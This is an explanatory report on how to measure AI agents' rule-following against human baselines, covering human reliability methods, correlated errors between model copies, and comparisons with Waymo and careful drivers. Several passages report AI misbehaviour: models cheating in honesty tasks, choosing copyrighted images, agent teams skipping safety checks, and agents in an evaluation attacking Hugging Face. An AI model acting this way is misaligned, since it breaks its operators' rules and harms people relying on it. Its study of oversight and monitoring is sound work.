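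Some researchers use theories about people to explain models without testing any people. Okamoto and colleagues used three theories of why people obey the law to explain how models choose a toner supplier. The theories stress fear of punishment, respect for whoever made the rule, and a sense of what others consider acceptable. Each fitted some of the results. The study did not test whether purchasing staff would also become less compliant after reading about a small and unlikely fine. Finding out would require a fairly simple experiment in which staff receive the same list of suppliers.

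### What makes a human baseline sound

Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 115 human baselines in AI research and concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to measure differences between people and models reliably. They offer a checklist for improving them. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)*, developers should describe the conditions of the human test and the resources participants could use, or explain why a human baseline would be inappropriate or impractical.

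The copyright study gave people and models almost identical instructions and the same pictures. Participants did not know that the researchers were interested in copyright, which makes their behavior more natural than that of hospital staff who can see an observer. Other features of the study, however, limit what its baseline can be used for.

The participants represent ordinary English speakers who do paid studies online. A design agency would expect its staff to check licenses without a reminder, so trained designers might well have a much lower rate than 36% under the neutral instructions. When the instructions mention copyright, untrained people already comply almost perfectly, so training could make little difference, and the lack of professionals hardly weakens the finding that people did better than models.

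Participants were paid about $3, based on $12 an hour for an expected 15 minutes. They earned nothing extra for choosing carefully, and finishing early raised their effective hourly pay. They may therefore have hurried under every version of the instructions, which could explain why urgency made no difference to them. Every version also told them to inspect all 200 pictures first, which allows 4.5 seconds per picture in 15 minutes. The scoring did not check whether they did so.

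Other studies handled effort differently. Köbis and colleagues paid people for following the instructions. Webson and colleagues paid a bonus for correct answers and excluded 93 participants, mainly because they had answered too quickly. Excluding careless people makes sense when studying what people can do, but less so when predicting what employees will do, since some employees are careless too.

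People saw the photographs, while the models' viewing tool returned a written description. The models may also have had clues that people lacked. In one variation, the researchers removed the copyright notices from the metadata, so only the pictures' appearance should have distinguished them. Yet GPT-5.1, told to respect copyright, chose a copyrighted picture for the website in only 19.2% of runs, compared with 14.6% when the notices were there and about 50% expected from blind choice. Something else, perhaps the file names, must have helped it tell the pictures apart. If people could not see the same clue, the models had an advantage and still did worse.

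Each person seems to have made one choice, while each model made 240 for every combination of task and version, so the human rate of 36.3% describes a group. It might mean that every person has roughly a one-in-three chance of choosing a copyrighted picture, or that about a third of people always choose one and the rest never do. The difference matters to an employer hiring one person, who in the second case could solve the problem by hiring someone who never chooses one. Researchers would have to test the same people repeatedly to find out which is true, and some participants would then guess the purpose of the study.

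The way researchers combine attempts can also affect the result. When Köbis and colleagues compared the four models, they ran each one four times on every instruction and classified the median total. Suppose that a model cheats fully in 90% of single attempts and otherwise reports honestly. Its median shows full cheating only if at least three of the four attempts do. If the attempts are independent, the probability is

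0.9⁴ + 4 × 0.9³ × 0.1 ≈ 0.948, or about 95%.

Taking the median can make a model that usually cheats look slightly more consistent than it is. People reported only once per instruction, so their results weren't smoothed.

Hui and colleagues report no confidence intervals, so readers may not realize that the 0.0% rate comes from about 15 people and the 10.8% rate from 240 runs. Participants could withdraw their data after learning the study's true purpose. If those who had chosen copyrighted pictures were more likely to withdraw, the reported human rates are too low.

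A larger sample would have been affordable. If people's true violation rate is around 2%, measuring it to within two percentage points takes about 200 people for each version of the instructions. At $3 per person, four groups of 200 would cost $2,400, plus the website's fees. Professional designers would cost far more. A company that wants to know how its own staff compare would do better to test them on its own pictures.

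## Rare disasters, denominators and shared failures

A study of a few hundred people can measure a violation rate of about 2%, but it reveals almost nothing about a failure that happens once in a million tasks. Employers may worry most about failures this rare, such as a payments agent sending the company's entire cash reserve to a stranger. People seem to be very good at avoiding such disasters, so this may be where models fall furthest short of them.

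### One fatal failure in ten billion decisions

Alyssa Vance made this case in 2022 in *Humans are very reliable agents*, which tries to explain why driverless cars had progressed much more slowly than language processing and image generation. Vance argued that researchers judge models by average performance, while a driver has to avoid the worst case. The top models read about 99.9% of handwritten digits correctly on a standard test, and Redwood Research, a lab working on worst-case performance, had reached about 99.997% with its text generators. Vance compared these figures with estimates for people.

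| Activity | What Vance counted | Assumed chances to fail | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | One death per 100 million miles | 100 per mile | 1 in 10 billion |
| Flying airliners | A handful of fatal crashes in 40 million flights | 100 per flight | about 1 in 1 billion |
| Cosmetic surgery | One death per 300,000 operations | 200 per operation | about 1 in 60 million |
| Shooting | 500 accidental deaths per 10 billion rounds | 1 per round | 1 in 20 million |
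| Serving at McDonald's | About ten racist outbursts a year, with 70 million customers a day | 1 per customer | about 1 in 2.5 billion |

The figure for driving depends on Vance's guess that drivers make 100 decisions a mile. At one decision a mile, they would have one fatal failure per 100 million decisions, and at 1,000 a mile, one per 100 billion. The same driving can therefore look 1,000 times more reliable under a different guess. Vance puts drivers about five orders of magnitude ahead of a very good model, but at one decision a mile, the gap with Redwood's 99.997% shrinks to a factor of about 3,000.

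Even that gap compares unlike things, because the figure for drivers counts deaths and the figure for the model counts wrong outputs. A driver who misreads a sign but brakes in time adds nothing to the death count, though the same kind of error would count against the model. A better comparison uses the same outcome for both and an observable unit, such as deaths per mile or money lost per million payments, which avoids having to define what counts as a decision.

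These estimates also depend on which events are counted in the numerator. The estimate for shooting leaves out suicides and homicides, which kill far more Americans than gun accidents do. When a commenter objected, Vance replied that intentional killing resembles misalignment (an AI system pursuing aims its developers did not intend) more than error. That distinction is sensible for studying mistakes, but an employer who wants to know whether an agent is controllable should worry at least as much about deliberate violations, so for this purpose the estimate omits the most important cases. Including them does not always change an estimate much. For commercial flights, Vance cites eight suspected pilot suicides in 50 years, out of roughly a billion flights.

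### Where the reliability comes from

Drivers can correct most of their bad decisions, and commenters on Vance's post also credited road and vehicle engineers with some of drivers' reliability. One described tests in which drivers steered more precisely with a joystick than with a wheel but crashed more, because extreme movements were easier to make by accident. Another pointed out that surgery used to be much deadlier, and that surgeons owe their present record to better tools, procedures and training.

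Vance's defenders replied that if people are reliable only with the help of certain procedures, and AI systems can't use those procedures, then people are still more reliable and should keep the job. This is a sound argument about whom to employ today. It doesn't show that people are easier to steer, because the comparison is between a clerk with a second signatory, a bank limit and a suspicious auditor, and a model that may have none of them.

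Giving the model the same safeguards may not be enough. As another commenter argued, everyday jobs have developed around the mistakes people tend to make. A payment form might ask the clerk to type the amount twice because people mistype numbers, but an AI agent that misread the invoice would enter the same wrong amount both times.

### How nuclear engineers estimate human error

Nuclear engineers estimate how often a person gets a single step wrong, before anyone has a chance to correct it. Their estimates make people look far less reliable than Vance's do. Kelly and Boring (2009), in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a course for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), put ordinary performance at one error in 100 to 1,000 attempts and exceptionally good performance at one in 10,000 to 100,000. They say lower probabilities are unrealistic, though regulators may be tempted to ask for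 them.

Both sets of figures can be right. Suppose drivers make 100 decisions a mile and get one in 1,000 wrong. They then make an error every ten miles, or ten million errors per 100 million miles, and one of those ten million kills someone. Kelly and Boring likewise say that most human errors have no consequences, and that people often catch the potentially serious ones themselves or have them caught by colleagues and safety systems. Engineers call this recovery. Vance's figure is the probability of an error multiplied by the probability that nothing stops it from becoming a death:

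1/1,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 1/10,000,000,000.

Historically, the most widely used method for estimating human error probabilities is THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. Swain and Guttmann set it out in 1983 in the *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*. Kelly and Boring describe roughly this procedure:

1. The analyst divides the task into small steps and looks up a nominal error probability for each one.
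2. The analyst multiplies it by a number from 1 to 10 to allow for stress, the type of task and the person's experience.
3. If failure at an earlier step makes failure at this one more likely, the analyst raises the probability.
4. The analyst multiplies the probabilities along each path that ends in failure, including the chance that nobody recovers the error, and adds up the paths.

The nominal values come from reactor control rooms, bomb-making, chemical plants and experts' estimates, so they are approximate. Each has an error factor that expresses the uncertainty. For example, a value of 0.001 with an error factor of 5 has a plausible range of 0.0002 to 0.005.

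SPAR-H, a simpler method used by the NRC, starts from only two nominal error probabilities, 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action. *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) describes an action as something like pressing a button or turning a dial, and diagnosis as all the thinking involved, even just deciding to act. The analyst then multiplies each value by factors for eight conditions, including time, stress and training. If only one condition differs from normal, the probabilities are as follows.

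| Condition | Diagnosis | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Everything normal | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Barely enough time | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Extra time | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| High stress | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| Extreme stress | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Little experience or training | 0.1 | 0.003 |
| Extensive experience or training | 0.005 | 0.0005 |
| Missing or misleading instruments | 0.5 | 0.05 |

SPAR-H is meant for reactor operators, but the payments clerk can illustrate it. In a quiet week, the clerk's chance of mishandling an unsigned invoice would be 0.01 for diagnosis plus 0.001 for action, a total of 0.011, or about one in 90. At the end of the financial year, having barely enough time would multiply both probabilities by 10 and high stress would double them again, giving 0.2 for diagnosis and 0.02 for action. Allowing for the chance of failing at both, the clerk's *h* would be about 0.216, roughly 20 times its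 quiet-week value, even though the clerk and the rule had not changed.

Several bad conditions together can push the product above 1, which is impossible for a probability. Whaley and colleagues then use a correction. If *N* is the nominal value and *F* is the product of the factors,

probability = *N* × *F* / (*N* × (*F* − 1) + 1).

A diagnosis with barely enough time, extreme stress and high complexity has *F* = 10 × 5 × 5 = 250. The simple product is 2.5, and the corrected probability is about 0.72.

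These values can't be used directly as *h* in the original argument. Whaley and colleagues base the action value on slips and lapses, and the table doesn't account for pilots who know the go-around rule and land anyway. The pilots' 97% deviation rate is about 100 times the nominal value for diagnosis, largely because many of those landings were choices. The nominal values are a better guide to what trained people do when they are trying to follow the rule. GPT-5.5's 1.0% rate of unsafe completions after a reminder happens to equal the nominal value for diagnosis, but it covers a whole task rather than a single step.

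### Two checkers who miss the same thing

Recovery can greatly reduce the risk of harm, but only if the second attempt doesn't fail for the same reason as the first. In an example from Kelly and Boring, operators have to isolate two of a reactor's cooling systems from each other, and they fail if two valves both stay open. The operators have a 0.01 probability of failing to close the first valve. If the second were just as easy to close and the failures were independent, both valves would stay open once in 10,000 attempts. Kelly and Boring instead give a 0.5 probability of failing to close the second valve after failing to close the first, so both stay open once in 200 attempts.

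That 0.5 is close to THERP's value for high dependence, where dependence is the degree to which one failure makes another more likely. Suppose two clerks check the same invoices and each, working alone, misses a share *P* of the forgeries. THERP has five formulas for the chance that one clerk misses a forgery the other has missed. The last two columns use *P* = 1%.

| Dependence | Formula | Chance of missing it too | Both miss it |
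|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *P* | 1% | 0.01% |
| Low | (1 + 19*P*) / 20 | about 6% | 0.06% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*P*) / 7 | about 15% | 0.15% |
| High | (1 + *P*) / 2 | 50.5% | 0.505% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 1% |

Under high dependence, the second check only halves the number of missed forgeries, whereas an independent check would reduce it a hundredfold. Training the second clerk hardly helps. Even if that clerk's own miss rate fell to 0.1%, the two would still jointly miss about 0.5% of forgeries, because (1 + *P*) / 2 cannot fall below one half. The company would do better to make the checks less alike, for instance by having the second clerk phone the supplier.

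The formulas are less scientific than they look. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, point out that the degrees of dependence behind them (5%, 14.3% and 50% for the three middle levels) had no documented basis. The handbook recommended revising them when data became available, but engineers have used them unchanged for over four decades. Yang and Park estimate the degree of dependence, *a*, from experiments. If *c* is the share of first failures that a second failure follows, their formula amounts to

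*a* = (*c* − *P*) / (1 − *P*).

They applied it to students operating a simulated reactor, because professionals rarely made errors on such a simple simulator. The eight pairs of steps they list had degrees of dependence from about 20% to 100%. These numbers are very rough, since each pair involved at most 16 students. Pairs with little dependence may also be missing, because at least one student failed both steps in every listed pair.

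The fingerprint studies allow a similar estimate for trained people who check evidence separately. In the 2025 study, examiners wrongly excluded about 5% of true matches, and second examiners reproduced 15% of those errors. This gives *a* = (0.15 − 0.05) / 0.95 ≈ 11%, between THERP's low and moderate levels. In the earlier FBI study, examiners wrongly excluded 7.5% of true matches and repeated 30% of their own wrong exclusions when they saw the same pairs months later, which gives *a* ≈ 24%. So colleagues who work separately seem to be fairly good checks on one another, and better than a second look by the same person. But the two studies used different prints, and some of the dependence must come from pairs that are hard for everyone.

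Nuclear analysts disagree about when to assume dependence. Whaley and colleagues explain that in THERP, which deals with small steps such as pressing buttons, analysts have to justify leaving dependence out. In SPAR-H, which deals with larger tasks, they treat it as the exception. They think it arises mainly from a mindset, such as a wrong idea of what is happening in the plant, and ends when new information corrects that idea. Dependence is more likely when the same people act close together in time, in the same place and without new cues. They also expect it when a checker who knows and trusts the operator stands beside them and doesn't use a form.

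Some analysts set a minimum for the joint probability of several human errors, even when multiplying the separate probabilities gives a smaller number. Presley, Parry and colleagues (2016) note that people often treat this minimum as an absolute limit, though it may originally have been meant to make analysts look for dependence between the errors that they had overlooked.

### Many copies of one model

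When a company has one copy of a model pay invoices and another copy check the payments, the conditions are close to those that Whaley and colleagues describe. Both copies have the same training, usually read the same documents within seconds of each other, and may receive no new information. The company should therefore expect substantial dependence between the two copies' errors unless its measurements show otherwise.

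Some results in earlier sections support this. GPT-5 tended to fail several versions of the same instruction, so it was more likely to fail a second attempt at a difficult instruction than its average score suggests. The AI judge that Mishra and colleagues used gave the same label more than 90% of the time when they reran it, though it disagreed with people in most cases. A second copy would probably have repeated most of its mistakes.

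Using models from different developers should help, but it does not guarantee that their errors are independent. Hua and colleagues used a committee of three such models, and its majority vote still missed four of the five violations that people found in the office tasks. If each model had caught 80% of violations independently, the majority would have missed only about 10%, and missing four of five would have been extremely unlikely. So either the models were individually poor at this task or they missed the same violations, and the published totals aren't enough to tell which.

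Shared failures also change what an average error rate implies about risk. Suppose a company has 1,000 clerks, each of whom has a 1% chance of releasing an unsigned payment on a given day, independently of the others. About ten clerks will do so on an average day, and between 4 and 16 will on roughly 19 days out of 20. Now suppose the company replaces them with 1,000 copies of one model, which behave perfectly on 99 days out of 100 but all release an unsigned payment on the remaining day, perhaps because a software update changed the wording of an approval form. The deviation rate is 1% in both cases, but the company can budget for about ten unsigned payments a day, whereas 1,000 in one day could bankrupt it.

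Real clerks are not fully independent, since they share managers, training and deadlines, and a change to the form might confuse them too. But people differ more than copies do. In the fingerprint studies, for example, a single examiner made more than half of the false identifications. One model's failures can also be very severe. Lee and colleagues recount that agents in an OpenAI evaluation attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, and an average score would not reflect how severe that was.

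### Teams of agents

Agents can also become less careful because they are part of a team. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams in which a project manager and eight programmers all ran on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so no program could do both, and the agents had to choose which goal to sacrifice.

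Teams of agents caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than single agents did. The gap was about 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest of the five models. It was about 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others. A test of one agent is therefore a poor guide to how a team of the same agents will behave, and a stronger model does not reliably narrow the gap.

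No form of extra review consistently brought teams back to the level of a single agent. Srinivasan and colleagues tried dedicated reviewers, peer review among programmers, and review by the manager, and they also told reviewers to look for safety problems in the whole system. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety requirements document and to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the entire system, with authority to change anyone's code.

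Their main explanation is diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists know from bystanders who fail to help because others are present. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, and less likely to fix harm when they noticed it. Across the five models, single agents caught about 24 percentage points more sepsis cases than teams. Adjusting statistically for whether anyone had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it reduced the difference to about 4 points. Another Claude model labeled these behaviors from the transcripts, so the labels may contain errors. The explanation also fitted the news task less well.

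This shows how a second check can lose its value when agents rely on each other to catch problems. It doesn't show whether their errors are correlated, because it doesn't test whether two agents miss the same problem when each is trying to find it. Suppose two clerks would each miss 1% of forgeries working alone, but each relaxes and misses 10% when the other is also checking. Even if their misses are independent, they jointly miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, no better than one careful clerk. Human crews can also rely on each other this way. In the landing accident at Burbank, the first officer heard the warnings but assumed the captain was dealing with the problem.

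Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and the two goals always conflicted in their tests, so the gaps may be smaller in ordinary work. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) warn in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* that teams may also go wrong through imitation.

### What testing can show

A company might hope to rule out rare disasters by testing an agent many times. If the true failure rate is *p* and trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record is the one at which this chance is 5%:

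(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a system completes *n* trials without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate at 95% confidence is about 3/*n*. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 60 | about 5% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million |
| 30 billion | 1 in 10 billion |

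The first row matches the auditors' sample of 60 in the PCAOB standard. In the copyright experiment, people scored 0% on two tasks, but only about 15 people did each task, so the true rate could have been as high as 18%.

Test suites for AI agents usually contain hundreds or thousands of tasks. An agent that fails once per 1,000 tasks could still get a perfect score on 3,000 of them, yet it would fail 1,000 times a year if it handled a million payments annually. If the true rate were one failure per million tasks, an agent would complete a suite of 5,000 tasks without failing 99.5% of the time. Suites of this size can detect common failures, but they cannot show that an agent meets a standard like Vance's.

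Even 3/*n* is too low if the trials resemble one another. A company that runs 300 tasks ten times each has 3,000 trials, but if an agent that passes a task once always passes it, the company has learned about only 300 tasks, and the upper limit is 1% rather than 0.1%. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real work. A fraudster looks for the one invoice that fools the agent, so a low failure rate on randomly chosen invoices offers little protection. Vance worried that engineers would produce AI systems that are almost always safe but fail catastrophically in conditions nobody anticipated. More tests of the same kind would not find those conditions.

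No individual person could pass such a test either. Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year for 50 years without killing anyone has shown only that their rate is probably below one death per 167,000 miles, a limit 600 times the national average. The national average is precise because it pools the miles of millions of drivers. A company would need 300 million miles without a death to show with the same confidence that its driverless car was no deadlier than the average driver.

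A widely used model can build up a track record much faster than a person, and developers can run it through millions of simulated tasks. But that record belongs to a particular version. When a developer replaces the model, nobody knows how much of the old record still applies. Every copy may change at once, whereas a workforce usually changes a few people at a time.

When a disaster is too rare to measure by testing, engineers estimate the rates of the more common failures that lead to it and multiply them. Suppose the payments agent tries to release an unsigned payment in 1% of cases, a second model misses 1% of those attempts, and a spending limit at the bank fails to stop 1% of what gets through. A few hundred trials can give a rough check on each of these rates. If the three failures are independent, an unsigned payment goes out in one case in a million. If the second model's failures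 are highly dependent on the first's, its miss rate rises to 50.5% and the overall rate to about one in 20,000. If the bank limit's failures are also highly dependent on the earlier ones, the overall rate is about one in 390.

The result varies by a factor of more than 2,500 even though the individual error rates stay the same, so the company needs to measure the dependence between the models' errors. It can give the second model real violations by the first and count how many it misses. An agent that breaks the rule 1% of the time would take about 30,000 runs to produce 300 violations. Pressure to finish could reduce that to about 700 runs, at the 43.6% average violation rate for document rules in *Unfinished-Bench*, though violations under pressure may be easier or harder to spot than ordinary ones. A fixed spending limit is less likely to fail in the same cases as the agents, because the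 bank's software doesn't read the invoice.

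## Which people or procedures to compare with

A company may know how often its payments agent breaks the two-signature rule, and how often the checks around it fail, and still not know whether to deploy it. It also has to decide whose record the agent should beat. There are at least seven comparison classes it could use:

- The average practitioner: the mean of everyone who does this kind of work, including the careless.
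- The careful and competent practitioner: someone trained, sober and rested who is trying to follow the rules.
- The best expert: whoever has the lowest error rate in the field.
- The person who would actually do the work: this company's clerk, or the temp it would otherwise hire.
- The whole procedure: the clerk, the second signatory and the bank's limit together.
- A person assisted by AI: the clerk, with the agent preparing each payment for approval.
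- No service at all: the invoice waits.

An agent can easily beat one of these and lose to another.

### The average practitioner

Many companies compare AI with the average human. *Companies want AI to be better than the average human* (Kahn, 2025) reports an example that Simon Robinson, executive editor of the news agency Reuters, gave at a roundtable in Oxford. He said Reuters had committed to using an AI tool to produce news only if the tool's average error rate was lower than that of people doing the same task. Reuters now uses AI to translate stories because the software makes fewer errors on average than human translators.

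Average human reliability is a suitable baseline for decisions about large volumes of work when errors do about equal harm and the system would take over from good and bad workers alike. For example, an agency that translates thousands of stories can estimate its total errors by multiplying the average number of errors per story by the number of stories.

The average can be far from typical, though. Suppose that nine of a company's ten clerks each release 0.5% of the unsigned payments they receive, and the tenth releases 15.5%. The mean is 2%. An agent that releases 1.5% has a lower error rate than the mean, but three times the rate of nine of the clerks. If all ten handle the same number of payments, replacing everyone with the agent would lower the company's rate to 1.5%, while replacing only the tenth clerk would lower it to 0.6%. This example is invented, but one examiner similarly made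 most of the false identifications in the 2025 fingerprint study.

Averages can also hide the worst errors. Kahn describes an experiment in which the oil company BP gave a language model the exam that its safety engineers have to pass. The model scored 92%, better than the average person who takes the exam. But Utham Ali, who leads responsible AI at BP, said the team was not confident enough to deploy it, because they didn't know why the model had missed the other 8% of the questions or how often people would have missed them.

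BP could probably use old exam papers to check whether engineers miss the same questions as the model. If most do, the model adds no new weakness. But if nearly every engineer gets those questions right, and one of them is about when to shut down a plant, the model's higher average score offers little reassurance.

### How Waymo's average driver is built

The most thorough comparisons with an average practitioner come from driverless cars. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is the latest peer-reviewed comparison by researchers at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities. Over 56.7 million miles without a human driver, Waymo's cars had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than the human benchmark, according to a summary in *Automated vehicles* (2026), a UK Department for Transport consultation on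 safety rules for self-driving cars.

On its website, Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. These are crashes per million miles:

| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The first row is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 expected from the benchmark. Because there were so few crashes, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from roughly 85% to 99%. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has not yet driven far enough to detect a difference.

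The researchers construct the human benchmark in four steps:

1. They take police-reported crashes and total miles driven for passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, leaving out freeways.
2. They count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. Two cars that hit each other make one crash but two crashed vehicles, and Waymo's own rate counts vehicles. In 2022 the national rate was 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles, so using the wrong unit would make Waymo look nearly twice as bad.
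3. They raise the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police.
4. They give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo's cars drive most, because busy districts have more crashes.

The third step matters less than one might expect. Without it, the human injury rate would be about 2.56 per million miles (3.77 × 0.68), and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to 74%.

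Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) who do not work for Waymo, corrected for unreported crashes by adjusting Waymo's figures rather than the human ones. In *Rise of the machines*, they read a description of each Waymo crash and removed those they judged a reasonable person would not have reported to the police. Waymo's crash rate between 2021 and 2024 was then 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same areas. These judgments are subjective, but it is reassuring that two quite different corrections both leave a large gap.

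The gap between Waymo's crash rate and people's varies by city. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports a rate 76% lower than people's in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where there were few crashes. Waymo's own figure for San Francisco is 90% fewer injury crashes. The figures cover different years and kinds of crash, but the choice of human drivers may also contribute to the difference. The IIHS human rates cover whole urban areas, while Waymo's benchmark is weighted towards the districts its taxis serve. If those districts are more dangerous, a comparison with drivers from the whole urban area makes Waymo look worse than it should.

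Driverless taxis are also often empty, which complicates the comparison. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared crashes of driverless cars from several operators with a national sample of crashes of human-driven cars. Someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human ones. When the driverless car had a passenger on board, the figure was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap in severity. Waymo replies that the reduction in its airbag figures, which don't depend on whether anyone is in the car, is similar to the reduction in its injury figures.

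Self-driving cars sometimes travel empty, which reduces injuries because there are no occupants to hurt. A comparison with human drivers should count this benefit if a city wants fewer injuries, but exclude it if an engineer wants to know whether the software drives better than a person.

### Careful and competent drivers

Waymo's benchmark includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. UK law uses a stricter comparison group. Section 2 of the Automated Vehicles Act, *Statement of safety principles* (2024), requires the government to write principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The principles must also aim to make British roads safer than they would be without automated vehicles.

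Before the Act, the Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, considered three standards: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident, and safer than the average driver. Everyone who responded to them agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed about which standard to choose. The Department for Transport now proposes the competent and careful driver as the minimum standard and points out that this is stricter than using the average driver.

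Invented numbers can show how much stricter. Suppose that careful drivers have one crash per million miles, and that impaired or distracted drivers, who drive 5% of all miles, have ten. The average is then

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45 crashes per million miles.

A driverless car that crashes 20% less often than the average driver would crash 16% more often than a careful driver, so it would satisfy a rule like Reuters' but fail the UK's.

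Waymo's cars would probably pass both. Their injury-crash rate is 18% of the human benchmark, so careful drivers would do better only if their own rate were even lower. If bad drivers account for 5% of miles, they would have to crash more than 90 times as often as careful drivers to make that true. This is a rough argument based on American roads, and it assumes the benchmark is right.

Nobody can currently measure the crash rate of sober, attentive drivers. Police records may show whether a driver who crashed was drunk, but a crash rate also requires the number of miles that sober, attentive people drive, and Waymo says this figure is not readily available. In its own safety tests, Waymo compares its software with a model of a driver who is unimpaired and always has their eyes on the hazard. The nearest real-world equivalent compares Waymo's insurance claims with those of people who drive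 recent car models, who tend to crash less. Waymo's reduction in injury claims was 92% compared with all drivers and 90% compared with drivers of recent models.

The UK's draft principles don't set a numerical target, such as a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The Department for Transport decided against one because early fleets will be too small for statistically significant results, crash rates differ between types of road, and some police forces' records are unreliable. The draft instead describes how a careful driver behaves, for example by anticipating hazards, obeying traffic law and adapting to the weather. It therefore identifies which drivers to compare with but gives no baseline for their reliability.

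Under the tenth draft principle, any data from human drivers should come from comparable places and sufficiently represent British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. Waymo's published benchmark would not qualify because it covers American drivers of every kind. Very little suitable data exists, so a developer would have to find or create it.

Regulators also have wide discretion in defining "careful and competent". The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a definition based on the driving skill needed to start training as a driving examiner, which most careful drivers probably don't have.

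Careful people are a suitable comparison when deciding whether a system may work without supervision, because an employer or regulator would expect the same care of a person in that position. The comparison misleads when careful people are not the realistic alternative. In the invented example, a regulator that bans the self-driving car, which has 1.16 crashes per million miles, leaves passengers with human drivers who average 1.45.

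A system can also match careful people without improving safety. If driverless taxis were as safe as careful drivers but replaced only careful taxi drivers, they would not make existing trips safer. If they also attracted people who would otherwise have stayed at home, the extra trips would slightly increase the number of crashes. The Department for Transport expects vehicles that meet the careful standard to make roads safer overall, but these taxis would meet only the first of the Act's two aims.

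### The best expert

The best expert is the right comparison when a system would take over cases that now go to a specialist. For example, a hospital that wants a system to take over referrals for hormonal diseases should compare it with endocrinologists, not the non-specialists whom Frey and colleagues tested.

Comparing an AI system with an endocrinologist is much less useful when the patient can't get an appointment with one. A system that is worse than the specialist may still be much better than the family doctor who would otherwise decide alone.

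The person with the best record in a group may owe it partly to luck. Suppose that 20 clerks each have a true deviation rate of 2%, and each receives 50 unsigned payments a year. Each clerk has a 0.98^50 ≈ 36% chance of releasing none of them, so about seven clerks will finish the year with a perfect record. If the company picks one of those seven as its best expert, it will demand a deviation rate of zero from the agent, even though that clerk will probably release an unsigned payment or two over the next couple of years. The company can avoid this by choosing the expert on one year's results and calculating the baseline from the next year's.

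Anyone who compares AI steering with the best people has to define "best", because a baseline set by the firearms examiners with the fewest errors would reward a system for saying "inconclusive".

### The person who would actually do the work

When a company replaces a particular team with AI, the obvious comparison is with that team. In the comments on *Humans are very reliable agents*, one reader objected that average driving statistics include drunk and tired drivers, and that a self-driving car should have to match a rested, attentive one. Another replied that the car should be compared with whomever it replaces. At first that is the average taxi driver, who probably isn't drunk. But if robotaxis are cheaper than ordinary taxis, they may also replace people who would have driven home drunk.

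Whether the hypothetical car with 1.16 crashes per million miles improves safety depends on which drivers it replaces. Over a million miles, it adds 0.16 crashes if it replaces careful taxi drivers, who have one, and prevents 8.84 if it replaces impaired drivers, who have ten. It would reduce crashes overall if impaired drivers would otherwise have driven 2% of its miles and careful taxi drivers the rest.

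This class is often the hardest to measure from outside. Waymo says no public data allows a comparison with taxi or ride-hailing drivers across a wide range of crash types. An employer can measure it more easily by observing its own staff, preferably without telling them when.

Comparing an AI with the present staff is misleading when the staff are doing badly for reasons the employer could fix. At the Argentine hospital that Castro and colleagues studied, staff cleaned their hands before only 15.3% of patient contacts. A care robot that disinfected itself 20% of the time would do better than they did and still endanger patients. Hand-hygiene compliance in Beijing rose after training and feedback, so before replacing a weak team, an employer should ask how well the team would do if the same money went to training and supervision.

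### The whole procedure

Companies and hospitals often don't rely on one person's judgment, so a system that beats one person may still be worse than the arrangement it replaces. In Sweden, two radiologists read each mammogram, an X-ray used to screen for breast cancer. A Swedish trial therefore compared AI-supported screening with that procedure. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on about 106,000 women randomly assigned to two groups. In one group, two radiologists read every scan without AI. In the other, an AI system assigned each scan to one or two radiologists and helped them detect suspicious areas.

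| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
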